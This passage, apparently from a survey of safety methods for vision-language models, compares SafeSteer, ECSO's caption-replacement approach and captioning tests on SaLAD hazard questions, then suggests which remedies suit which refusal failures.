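*SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also intervenes while the model is writing its answer. A small classifier scores the likely next tokens for harm, and the model favours the safer ones. The method also shifts the hidden state when the classifier labels a request harmful. For Qwen2.5-VL, unsafe responses on FigStep fell from 35.2% to 1.8%. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 21.3% to 15.4%, but the MM-Vet score dropped from 57.5 to 52.2. Generation slowed by about 5%.

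### Replacing the image with a caption

If a model refuses harmful text more reliably than harmful images, a developer can turn images into text. ECSO, a 2024 method, first lets the model answer normally and then asks it whether its answer is safe. If it responds that the answer is unsafe, the model captions the image and answers again using the caption in place of the image. This requires no training or access to hidden states.

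ECSO depends on the model detecting that its first answer was unsafe. In D'Incà and colleagues' captioning test, it raised Molmo2's refusal rate for unsafe images from 0.2% to 37.0% but changed the other four models' rates by less than five points. Zeng and colleagues found that it also slowed Qwen2.5-VL from 98 to 29 tokens per second and lowered its MM-Vet score from 57.5 to 16.1, although Qwen3-VL's score rose slightly. Qwen2.5-VL may have flagged many harmless answers and then lost the details it needed.

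Captions also fail when they omit the detail that makes a situation dangerous. In January 2026, Lou and colleagues tested this on 400 SaLAD questions, replacing every image with a caption. The table shows the share of dangerous situations in which the model gave an adequate warning.

| Model | With image | With caption | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 32.0% | 36.5% | 24.5% |
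| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33.0% | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 28.5% | 18.5% | 22.0% |

Judging from the scores, about 200 of the questions were dangerous, so the changes for Llama and Qwen amount to only nine and eleven answers. The loss for InternVL is clearer, and its captions were no better than no image information. A caption might say "a plant in a living room" and leave out the air conditioner beneath the pot. Captions work better when the harmful object is the main subject of the picture.

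### Matching the remedy to the failure

If the finished model answers harmful text requests that the original language model refused, its weights need to be changed to restore those refusals. Safety tuning after visual training is the most effective remedy in Lee and colleagues' comparison. If the model then refuses more harmless requests, merging is a sensible next step. Freezing the middle layers during visual training can reduce the damage but leaves most of it. MARS is a poor choice here because it relies on the language model still refusing harmful text requests.

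If a model still refuses harmful text requests but images weaken those refusals, mixing image safety examples into instruction tuning requires the fewest resources of the options with good evidence. MMAligner may suit a finished model that the developer can still train. For a model that nobody can retrain, MARS has the best-documented trade-off, if its accuracy holds up on the questions users will ask.

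Refusal steering cannot help much if the model never recognised the danger. If the encoder fails to distinguish a harmful object, the model needs a better encoder, higher resolution or training images that show the difference. For everyday hazards like the potted plant, the model needs training on answers that name the risk, because a refusal would leave the user without the warning. SPA-VL's results on SaLAD suggest that such training can help, although even the best of the three tuned models warned adequately in fewer than half of the dangerous situations.
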